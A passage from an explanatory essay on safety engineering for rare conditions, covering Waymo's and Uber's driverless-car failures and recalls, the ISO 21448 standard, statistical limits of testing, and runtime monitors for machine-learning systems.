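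Uber then simulated the crash using software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and correctly predicted that she would cross. It started braking with more than 4 seconds left and avoided her.

Uber ran this test itself, on an event its engineers had already studied in detail. The result is good evidence that they had fixed this failure, but weaker evidence about how the software would handle new conditions. Of the two changes to path prediction, keeping an object's earlier positions is likely to help more widely, because it could apply to any moving object that the software struggles to classify, such as a runaway shopping trolley. Adding jaywalking as a possible goal covers only one more pedestrian behaviour.

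Removing the delay could have brought back needless braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. At that speed a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45, so its software can wait longer before braking.

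## Waymo's driverless cars: school buses, dead traffic lights and floods (2025–2026)

After the Tempe crash, Uber tested its changes on a one-mile loop. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in ten large American cities. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, reports in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million miles, which most drivers will never meet, arises about twice a week somewhere in the fleet.

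Between September 2025 and April 2026, Waymo's cars mishandled school buses, a power cut and a flood. Engineers could have listed all three in advance. Unlike Uber's cars, Waymo's also had *remote assistance*, a fallback in which a person elsewhere responds to a car's request with information or advice.

### Cars that stopped and set off again

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, and stay stopped while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

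Waymo at first said that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* It gave a different explanation for a wider group of incidents in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA in December. Those cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, and then drove on too early.

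According to the recall report, the fault arose from two rules. One kept the car stopped beside a school bus with its lights flashing, and the other kept it from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. To apply the second rule, the software had to predict what those vehicles were about to do. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The new software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

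Each rule makes sense on its own. A driver blocking a bus that is about to pull out should move, but a bus with its stop arm extended is not about to pull out. The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so the engineers introduced the fault by changing another part of the program. Waymo fixed the software so that it no longer ranked clearing the path above staying still.

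Testers could probably have found this before the release by replaying recordings of earlier school-bus stops through the new software and checking that the simulated car stayed stopped. Waymo does not describe the tests that the August version passed. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. They installed the fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but it mainly meant notifying the regulator, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

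The August release cannot explain every case. Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo's engineers were investigating an increased rate of such cases, which implies that some cars had passed stopped buses before the increase.

Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by late November. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka,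 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo declined, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* by Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that five of Austin's cases occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. These cases are weak evidence that the repair failed, because they may have involved cars still running the old version. Waymo had claimed improvements in October, but some cars did not receive the November update until the 17th.

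### A wrong answer from Michigan

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, which also investigated the Tempe crash, describes a case that clearly came after the repair. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

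The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and the driver behind followed.

The car in Austin had stopped correctly and set off because the assistant gave it false information, so the fault described in the recall report was not involved. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber relied on a person to notice what its software missed. In its preliminary account of March 2026, the NTSB had not yet determined why the assistant gave that answer.

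NHTSA had seen the possibility nearly six weeks earlier, when it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what part remote assistance played around school buses, and what criteria the software or an assistant used to decide that a car could pass one.

A wrong "Yes" leaves a car waiting needlessly, but a wrong "No" can send it past children crossing the road. Waymo could guard against the second mistake by requiring another assistant to agree before a car moves. But two people looking at the same unclear picture would tend to make the same mistake, as Ariane 5's duplicate units did, so the benefit might be small. Second opinions would also double the number of these questions assistants have to answer.

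### The federal query

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether an earlier repair was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, gives the date as 6 November. Most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

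"A majority" is hard to interpret without the total, which Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA is keeping confidential. Most of the fleet ran the faulty version for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November. If incidents then continued for another 19 weeks, stopping at the end of March, and the repair made no difference to the weekly rate, about 68 percent of the incidents in those 28 weeks would have come after it. If only just over half did, the weekly rate fell by about half. This estimate ignores school holidays, growth in the fleet and incidents before September, but it shows that most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if the repair helped a good deal.

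The repair did not end the problem. It removed one reason the cars passed school buses, but the law and the regulator's concern cover passing for any reason. Waymo's point about citations has some merit in Austin, where Koopman notes that the buses carry enforcement cameras, but less in Atlanta, where reports depend on somebody seeing the car. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

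### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, three weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car at a dark signal sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it should go. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

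Waymo's account includes no staffing figures or waiting times, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten assistants each take an average of one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer ten a minute. On an ordinary day the fleet sends four requests a minute. If requests arrive at random and answering times vary at random, the standard queueing formula implies that fewer than one request in 100 has to wait.

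In a blackout the fleet sends 15 requests a minute. When requests arrive at a rate *λ* that is higher than the capacity *C*, then after *t* minutes

backlog = (*λ* − *C*) × *t*, and the wait for a new request = backlog / *C*.

| | Ordinary day | Small outage | Large outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Answers possible per minute | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Almost none | A few at most | 150 |
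| Wait for a new request | Almost none | Seconds | 15 minutes |

If the requests then fell back to four a minute, the assistants would need another 25 minutes to clear the backlog.

A blackout easily produces 30 consecutive minutes with 15 or more requests each, because it prompts every car in the area to send a request at once. If requests were unrelated and averaged four a minute, a single such minute would occur about once in five weeks, and 30 in a row practically never. A manager who assumed that the requests were unrelated would therefore have thought ten assistants were plenty.

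The column for a small outage suggests why Waymo's earlier experience did not reveal the problem. The company writes that its confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. In the illustration, a power cut that doubles the number of requests causes almost no delay, which looks like evidence that the arrangement is sound. Long delays develop only when requests exceed ten a minute, because the queue then keeps growing until the outage ends.

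The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (not to be confused with Brian Cantwell Smith) was among those who had thought of this condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he recalls that he and a fellow researcher, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants. He had also been pressing for four years for a stricter definition of the safe state that a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue. Waymo classes its system as "Level 4", which means that within its permitted area the car must deal with its own failures and come to a safe stop without a driver. In Walker Smith's view, a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice arguably belongs in Level 3, the level below.

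He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which would make matters worse than the table shows. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may release a car that cannot move because the car in front is still waiting for an answer. Before Waymo published its explanation, he offered other possible causes, including lost wireless communication and cars rejecting the advice they received. Waymo's account supports his explanation that requests exceeded capacity, but it does not rule out the others.

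During the outage, Waymo suspended its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over. Afterwards it began sending them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less delay. In the illustration, cutting requests by a little over a third would bring them below ten a minute and stop the queue from growing. Hiring enough assistants for the worst day would also work, but most would be idle on all other days.

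### Water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it away, though nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because any of them might slow for such water on faster roads without stopping.

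Waymo does not explain why the software slowed the car rather than stopping it. One plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and most standing water is shallow enough to drive through. Slowing down is a reasonable response when the danger is a skid, but not when the water is deep enough to carry the car away.

On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its cars' operational design domain as an immediate remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. How well this works depends on the quality of the forecasts and the list of flood-prone roads. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

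The quick restriction makes Waymo's decision in Austin harder to defend. School buses run on a timetable, so they are easier to avoid than flash floods. Keeping its cars off the road during school bus hours would have cost Waymo some business, but it would have protected children from every cause of the problem, including causes that engineers had not yet found.

In both the flood and the autumn school-bus cases, the cars detected the hazard but handled it wrongly, so better cameras would not have helped, nor would testing whether the software could recognise water or buses. Waymo's cars have also failed to recognise some hazards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones. On two days in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco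 Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes those entries to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both.

| Hazard | Did the car detect it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes, in the recall's cases | The software put clearing the path ahead of staying still |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | It stopped and asked | An assistant gave a wrong answer |
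| Flood, San Antonio | Yes | The car slowed but did not stop |
| Roadworks, Phoenix | No | The cars passed the closure signs |
| Roadworks, Bay Area | Not always | The software missed the zone or ranked other hazards above it |

An earlier recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), followed 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The company again attributed the fault either to how the software detected the object or to how it responded. Engineers need to know which, because more training examples may fix a failure to recognise an object, but software that ranks its priorities wrongly needs a different rule and a test in which two rules conflict.

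Waymo updated its cars' software for construction zones in June 2026 and resumed driving on freeways that month. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways five days later, and that the company suspended freeway rides in every city. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. As with the school buses, a fleet-wide update had not stopped cars from repeating the behaviour it was meant to correct.

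### Fewer crashes, unfamiliar failures

Waymo defends its cars by saying they crash much less often than human drivers. At the end of 2025 it claimed 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians, in the cities where it operates. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that by the time of the flood recall, Waymo had 170 million miles of data and described its cars as 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians. The two pedestrian figures are consistent, since a 92 percent reduction means human drivers have about 12.5 times as many such crashes.

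All these figures come from the company. NPR reports that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the broader claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. A fleet that drives mostly on city streets should be compared with people driving on city streets. Such comparisons are more reliable for serious injuries than for minor crashes, which people often don't report. A 91 percent advantage is large enough that a fair amount of error in the human figure would not eliminate it.

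A driverless fleet can have a good average safety record and still do badly in rare conditions. As an invented example, suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 crashes, 98 from ordinary causes such as speeding, drink and distraction, and 2 from unusual road conditions. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has 5 ordinary crashes and 6 in unusual conditions. The fleet has 89 percent fewer crashes overall but three times as many in unusual conditions. A passenger choosing a taxi on a normal day should care mostly about the overall figure.

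Crash figures also omit most of the failures described here. No car hit anyone while passing a school bus in the cases behind the recall, so those cases don't count toward the crash rate. The cars stranded in San Francisco delayed other traffic but didn't necessarily collide with it. Waymo's crash record does include a collision in January 2026, when one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time.

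Whether people drive better than Waymo's cars around school buses is disputed. Waymo said that its November update made its cars better than human drivers in this respect. Koopman puts the cars' record at perhaps ten times worse than people's, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate and does not show the calculation. On the morning of 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus. A fair comparison would divide illegal passes by the number of stopped buses encountered, for both people and Waymo, using the same bus cameras. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the figure missing on its side, the number of stopped school buses each of its vehicles has encountered.

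Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into floods, but one driver's lapse does not make another's more likely. Waymo's cars share their software, so several of them can make the same mistake on the same day, as seven did in the Bay Area. The company can correct thousands of cars within weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers, but an update can introduce a fault just as widely. Koopman points out that if the school-bus behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, Waymo had driven its earlier safe miles with different software. The recall report supports his point at least in part, because it dates the school-bus fault to the August release.

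A commenter on Koopman's post asked whether a machine that is much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations would be worth accepting. If the only choice were to accept or reject it, the answer would be yes, provided the overall figures are right. But Waymo could have taken its cars off Austin's streets during the school run and kept its advantage on ordinary journeys, so the overall crash rate is a poor reason for continuing to drive there at those times.

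### What generated scenes can test

Waymo also tests its software on rare events simulated by a generative AI model. The model can create scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, so engineers don't have to wait for a flood or send a car into one. They can also vary a scene, for instance by making the water deeper or the light poorer, and find the point at which the car's behaviour changes.

These tests suit the San Antonio failure well. The software already recognised flood water, so a generated scene of a flooded road might have revealed that the car slowed without stopping. But someone would first have had to decide that the car should stop. If the testers had treated slowing down as correct, as the software's designers may have done, generating more scenes would not have exposed the problem.

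Generated scenes are less reliable for testing detection. Real water may reflect laser pulses differently from generated water, and a model trained on few floods has little basis for reproducing those reflections accurately. Brian Cantwell Smith's argument about models also applies to the simulated world, since much of it was learned in training. Engineers can check the simulation against recordings of real floods, but they need the generator most for the events they have recorded least often.

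The other two failures required different tests. A perfect simulation of the street in Austin would have shown the car stopping for the bus and sending its question to an assistant. To find the weakness in the assistants' answers, Waymo would have had to put such questions to its real assistants, with the pictures and time pressure they have at work, and count the wrong answers. For the blackout, a calculation like the one above, using Waymo's own figures for its fleet and staff sizes, could have shown how large an outage its assistants could handle, without any need for realistic images of dark junctions.

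## Standards and arithmetic for conditions nobody has listed

Most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls happened because the car's design didn't suit the situation, not because a part had broken. The car industry has a standard for harm of this kind, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which complements an older standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies".

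*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that an insufficiency can be an incomplete requirement or a technical limitation, and that it may produce hazardous behaviour only in specific circumstances, called a triggering condition. For example, a camera may have limited contrast all day, but this matters only when it has to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun.

### Four kinds of scenario

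The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The case of the moon at Thule long predates the standard, but it would have passed through three of these areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The moon, once engineers had blocked its echoes | The moon, between the alarm and the repair |
| Unknown | Anything nobody has considered that does no harm | The moon, before 5 October 1960 |

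Developers begin by looking for hazards, insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They then test the design in the known hazardous scenarios and improve it until it handles them acceptably. During validation they search for unknown hazardous scenarios. Any they find then count as known, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies a draft of the standard to an emergency braking system. When ISO (2022) revised the 2019 version, it added a clause that requires developers to keep monitoring vehicles in use after release.

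In this way the unknown hazardous area should shrink, but nobody can directly measure what remains. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that developers must still show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets criteria they have defined. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating that risk.

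The four areas can also mislead because their size represents the number of scenarios, not the risk, a point that *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) takes from the standard. Developers who discover a thousand very rare scenarios may therefore reduce the risk less than those who discover one common scenario. Developers could also empty both hazardous areas by building a car that never moves, so *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the aim as minimising unsafe scenarios while keeping the system reasonably available.

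Uber's test operators routinely met jaywalkers, yet its software could not predict that a pedestrian would jaywalk. A company can move a scenario into the known area only if the people who have noticed it tell the people who write the software.

A second edition of the ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's catalogue.

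### Why testing every combination fails

Developers might try to find the unknown scenarios by listing conditions and testing every combination. Suppose they describe driving with 20 conditions, such as rain, light and road surface, and give each one five possible values. The number of combinations is

5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625,

or about 95 trillion. At a thousand simulated tests a second, they would need about 3,000 years.

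*Pairwise testing* requires far fewer tests. Testers choose a set of tests in which every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations to cover. Each test sets all 20 conditions, so it covers 190 of these combinations. If the tests are carefully arranged, 45 are enough.

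Pairwise testing works well for faults that need only two conditions to coincide. Patriot's range gate failed when a long run coincided with a fast target, and a pairwise test set would include that combination if both conditions were on the list. The Warsaw overrun involved four conditions, and 45 tests would miss at least 580 of the 625 combinations of their values.

Pairwise testing also shows that the amount of testing required isn't always the obstacle. Adding a twenty-first condition raises the number of possible combinations to 477 trillion, but 45 suitably chosen tests can still cover every pair. Patriot's developers could feasibly have included running time, but they did not expect it to matter.

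### What a clean record can prove

Another approach is to put a system into use and count how often it causes harm. This needs no list, since real roads supply their own conditions. If harmful events occur at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). Engineers whose fleet has driven n miles without an event can ask which rate would make so clean a record only 5 percent likely:

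e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were higher, the fleet would have had a more than 95 percent chance of at least one event.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Suppose, as a round figure, that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would then need to drive 300 million miles without a death before the upper bound on its death rate fell to the human rate. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in mid-2025, that would take nearly three years. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 474 million miles in total.

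The calculation assumes that the software and the mix of conditions stay the same. Strictly, the mileage count restarts with every update that could change the car's behaviour. Developers can argue that most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, but they need evidence for that other than the mileage.

Even 300 million miles may provide little evidence about a rare condition. A condition that arises once in 10 million miles would arise about 30 times. If none of those occasions led to a death, the upper bound on the chance of a death per occasion would still be about 10 percent.

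Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described a related limit in 1993, for software that must almost never fail. In a simple version of the argument, engineers begin with no idea of a program's failure rate and treat all rates as equally likely. If the program then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A program that has run for a year without failure therefore has only an even chance of getting through a second year. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving the next ten years, it would need to have already run for 990 years without failure.

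Engineers usually know something else about a program, such as that it has a simple design or a proof of correctness, and this can justify a stronger claim. But the stronger claim is only as good as that other evidence. Ariane 5's engineers were too confident in its software because it had flown successfully on Ariane 4.

### Estimating the surprises still to come

A fleet also meets odd events that do no harm, and these contain information about what it has yet to meet. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next odd event will be of a kind not seen before. If a log contains N events, and N₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then

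chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N.

Suppose a fleet has logged 400 unusual events, such as a horse on the road or a mattress falling from a van, and that 60 kinds of event have occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next unusual event will be of a kind not yet logged is 60/400, or 15 percent.

We can see why this works by treating each of the 400 events in turn as the last one. That event would have been new only if the log contained no other event of its kind, which is true of 60 events.

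If the fleet logs 200 unusual events a week, the engineers should therefore expect about 30 of the next week's events to be of kinds not yet in the log. That is a good reason to delay removing a human supervisor. The estimate falls as the log grows and fewer kinds in it have occurred only once.

The estimate depends on how people sort the events. If they count a horse, a cow and a deer as one kind, "large animal", the estimate drops, although the road is no safer. It also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, so engineers should not apply it to a new city or a first winter. It covers only events that a person or a system detected, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

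### Working within the limits

Neither lists nor mileage can rule out an unknown hazard, so engineers combine several precautions. Each relies on an assumption that has failed in at least one of the cases described earlier.

| Precaution | What it assumes | Where the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated operational design domain | The limits keep out the dangerous conditions | Uber's car hit Herzberg inside its domain |
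| Runtime check | Sensors can establish whether the condition holds | The A320's computers did not detect that it had touched down |
| Safety margin | Engineers know roughly how far conditions can vary | Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4 |
| Fallback | It is safe, and available when needed | Waymo's assistants could not keep up during the blackout |
| Staged release | Early use resembles later use | Waymo's confirmation rule had worked in smaller power cuts |
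| Reporting from use | Somebody notices a problem and the maker responds in time | Corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day late |

In a staged release, a developer gives new software to a few users first. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and 1 percent of its cars receive an update. Those cars drive 20,000 miles in the first week. If the update has a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles, the chance of seeing it that week is about 18 percent. If every car had the update, the fault would appear about 20 times that week. The small release limits the harm, but it may end before anyone has seen the fault. Running it for 15 weeks would raise the chance of seeing the fault at least once to 95 percent.

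Margins and fallbacks can protect against conditions nobody has listed, because they don't require anyone to identify the cause. A car that keeps a longer distance from the vehicle in front has more time to respond to a falling mattress, whether or not its designers considered that hazard. But designers still have to choose the size of the margin, and they usually base it on conditions they know.

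### Checks while the system is running

A runtime check is meant to detect when a system leaves its operational design domain, so that a fallback can take over. The simplest kind compares sensor readings with the domain's stated limits. If the domain limits only speed, rain and visibility, the check gives the same result for any two situations that match on those three, even though an unlisted condition can make one of them dangerous. For example, a check on Patriot's targets would not have helped with its slow clock unless somebody had also listed running time.

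Some checks need no list of conditions because they compare new inputs with the training data or read signals inside the trained model. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared these checks with a check on the domain, using a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing.

The domain check compared the aircraft's position and its angles of roll, pitch and yaw with the permitted range. A second check measured four properties of each picture, including brightness and saturation, and rejected values that were extreme compared with those of the training pictures. A third examined the model's internal signals and rejected any unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training. The researchers tried all three on 2,212 synthetic pictures of runways that the model had not seen.

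| Checks in use | Errors let through (% of all pictures) | Correct results rejected (% of all pictures) | Errors among rejected pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Position and angles | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Picture properties | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Internal signals | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

The last column, calculated from the published results, makes the checks look weaker than the halving of missed errors suggests. Together they rejected 41 percent of the pictures. Rejecting that many at random would have reduced missed errors to 12 percent, not much worse than the 10.5 percent achieved with the checks. Of the pictures that passed all three checks, 18 percent still contained an error, compared with 20 percent without any checks. Only the check on internal signals was much better than chance at picking out errors.

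The domain check is also meant to stop the system being used where nobody has promised that it will work, even though the model often gave correct answers there. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that these checks leave the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

They then added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the pictures. The domain check could not detect these changes because the aircraft's position and angles stayed the same. Their stated domain requires clear weather, but the data included no weather readings. A runtime check can therefore miss even a listed condition if nothing measures it.

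The other two checks had different weaknesses. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82 percent of the pictures. The check on picture properties caught all of these errors, while the check on internal signals caught only about one in 17. The noise that disrupted the model presumably disrupted its internal signals too, making that check unreliable when errors were common. But under medium frosted blur, the model was wrong on 39 percent of pictures, and the check on picture properties caught fewer than one in six of those errors.

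### Where the limits come from

A runtime check also depends on somebody having set sensible limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive these limits from hazards. For a self-parking car, they start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and work back to the events that could cause it and the conditions behind those events, such as fog, darkness or a low sun. They grade each condition on a measurable scale, where the worst grade of fog means visibility below 60 metres. While the car is running, a probabilistic network combines the readings into a confidence score for the car's object detector.

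They also let a program refine the limits using simulated drives, and some of the resulting rules are strange. If the figures for fog are visibility in metres, as in their table of limits, one pair of rules puts a fast car in heavy rain inside its domain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside when visibility is better. An engineer who read these rules would probably reject them, which is a good argument for rules that people can read.

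Engineers can also derive the whole domain from recorded data, without starting from hazards. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded situation as a point and surround it with a region of influence that fades with distance. For a new situation x, each recorded point i contributes an affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, and these combine into

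α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

Two nearby points that each contribute 0.5 give a total of 0.75. A situation counts as inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 10 percent of situations like the recorded ones would fall outside.

They tested this on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal, whose true domains they already knew. More than 99 percent of the situations the method accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59 percent of the valid test situations for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one, because large parts of both domains were missing from the recordings.

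Rejecting valid situations is a cautious kind of error. A more serious gap, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the result reflects where data are dense rather than which conditions are safe. If Uber had derived its domain from its test drives, jaywalkers would have been well inside it. The researchers can exclude situations they have labelled as outside the domain, but somebody must first recognise and label them. The researchers also did not test what happens when conditions in use differ from those in the recordings.

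### Adding probabilities, and leaving the road

The limits of a domain show which conditions can occur but not how often, and a tester needs to know both. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report 94 percent accuracy, and one who uses 100 of cats and 900 of dogs will report 86 percent. At the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, which Wiesbrock puts at four to three, the accuracy is 90.7 percent. He objects to estimating reliability from pairwise and similar tests for the same reason, since they include rare combinations far more often than users will meet them.

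His remedy is to attach probabilities to the domain. Engineers specify how often each condition occurs and describe how some conditions affect others, for example that rain reduces the number of pedestrians. An algorithm works out the probabilities of the combinations, and testers draw their tests at random from the result. If p is the expected failure rate and d the acceptable error in measuring it, the number of tests for 95 percent confidence is about

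n = (1.96 / d)² × p.

It takes about 15,000 tests to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand to within 50%, and about 15 million to measure a rate of one in a million to within 50%.

Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on a railway with one train, two road crossings and two cars. He treats the cars as independent of everything else, so their drivers do not slow down near the track. He reports that in earlier experiments even rough probabilities gave much better estimates than combinatorial tests did. He leaves a thorough trial on an actual AI system for later.

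That is plausible for estimating an average, but a random sample of 15,000 tests will probably miss a one-in-a-million condition. Pairwise tests are better at including rare values, so engineers have reason to use both methods, though neither will include a condition missing from the model.

An average can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. In another of his examples, a detector must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people at one-hundredth of that rate and dark-skinned people at twice that rate. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the target. He therefore proposes testing each group separately. The same approach would work for school buses or floods, provided somebody has thought to treat them as categories.

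All these methods suit machines whose surroundings engineers can measure. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending operational design domains to general AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots. She argues that nobody can assess the risks of such a model for every conceivable use. She points out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Developers, in her view, should likewise assess each intended use separately, stating the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at risk.

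This would at least make a company state whether it intended its chatbot to give medical advice. However, Khlaaf defines risk as a combination of a hazard's severity and its probability, and leaves others to work out how to estimate the probability. Her categories also lack the measurable limits that a runtime check needs. A car can compare its speed with a number, but a chatbot would have to infer from a user's words that the conversation had moved from homework to chest pain.

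## Medical models that passed their tests and failed in clinics

Khlaaf proposes that developers state each use they intend for a system, but for many tasks they can state little beyond the purpose. An eye specialist can recognise damage from diabetes in a photograph of a retina, but nobody has managed to write that skill down as rules about the brightness and colour of pixels. As Dario and colleagues point out, people mostly turn to machine learning when they cannot fully specify the task. They collect examples with the right answers, such as photographs that specialists have graded, and training adjusts a program until its answers match.

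The examples then serve as a specification, but nobody can check them for omissions the way a buyer can read Smith's refrigerator contract and notice that it leaves out the weight. If a collection has 100,000 graded photographs and nurses took all of them in darkened rooms, the darkened room is part of the specification, although nobody wrote it down.

### What a held-out test measures

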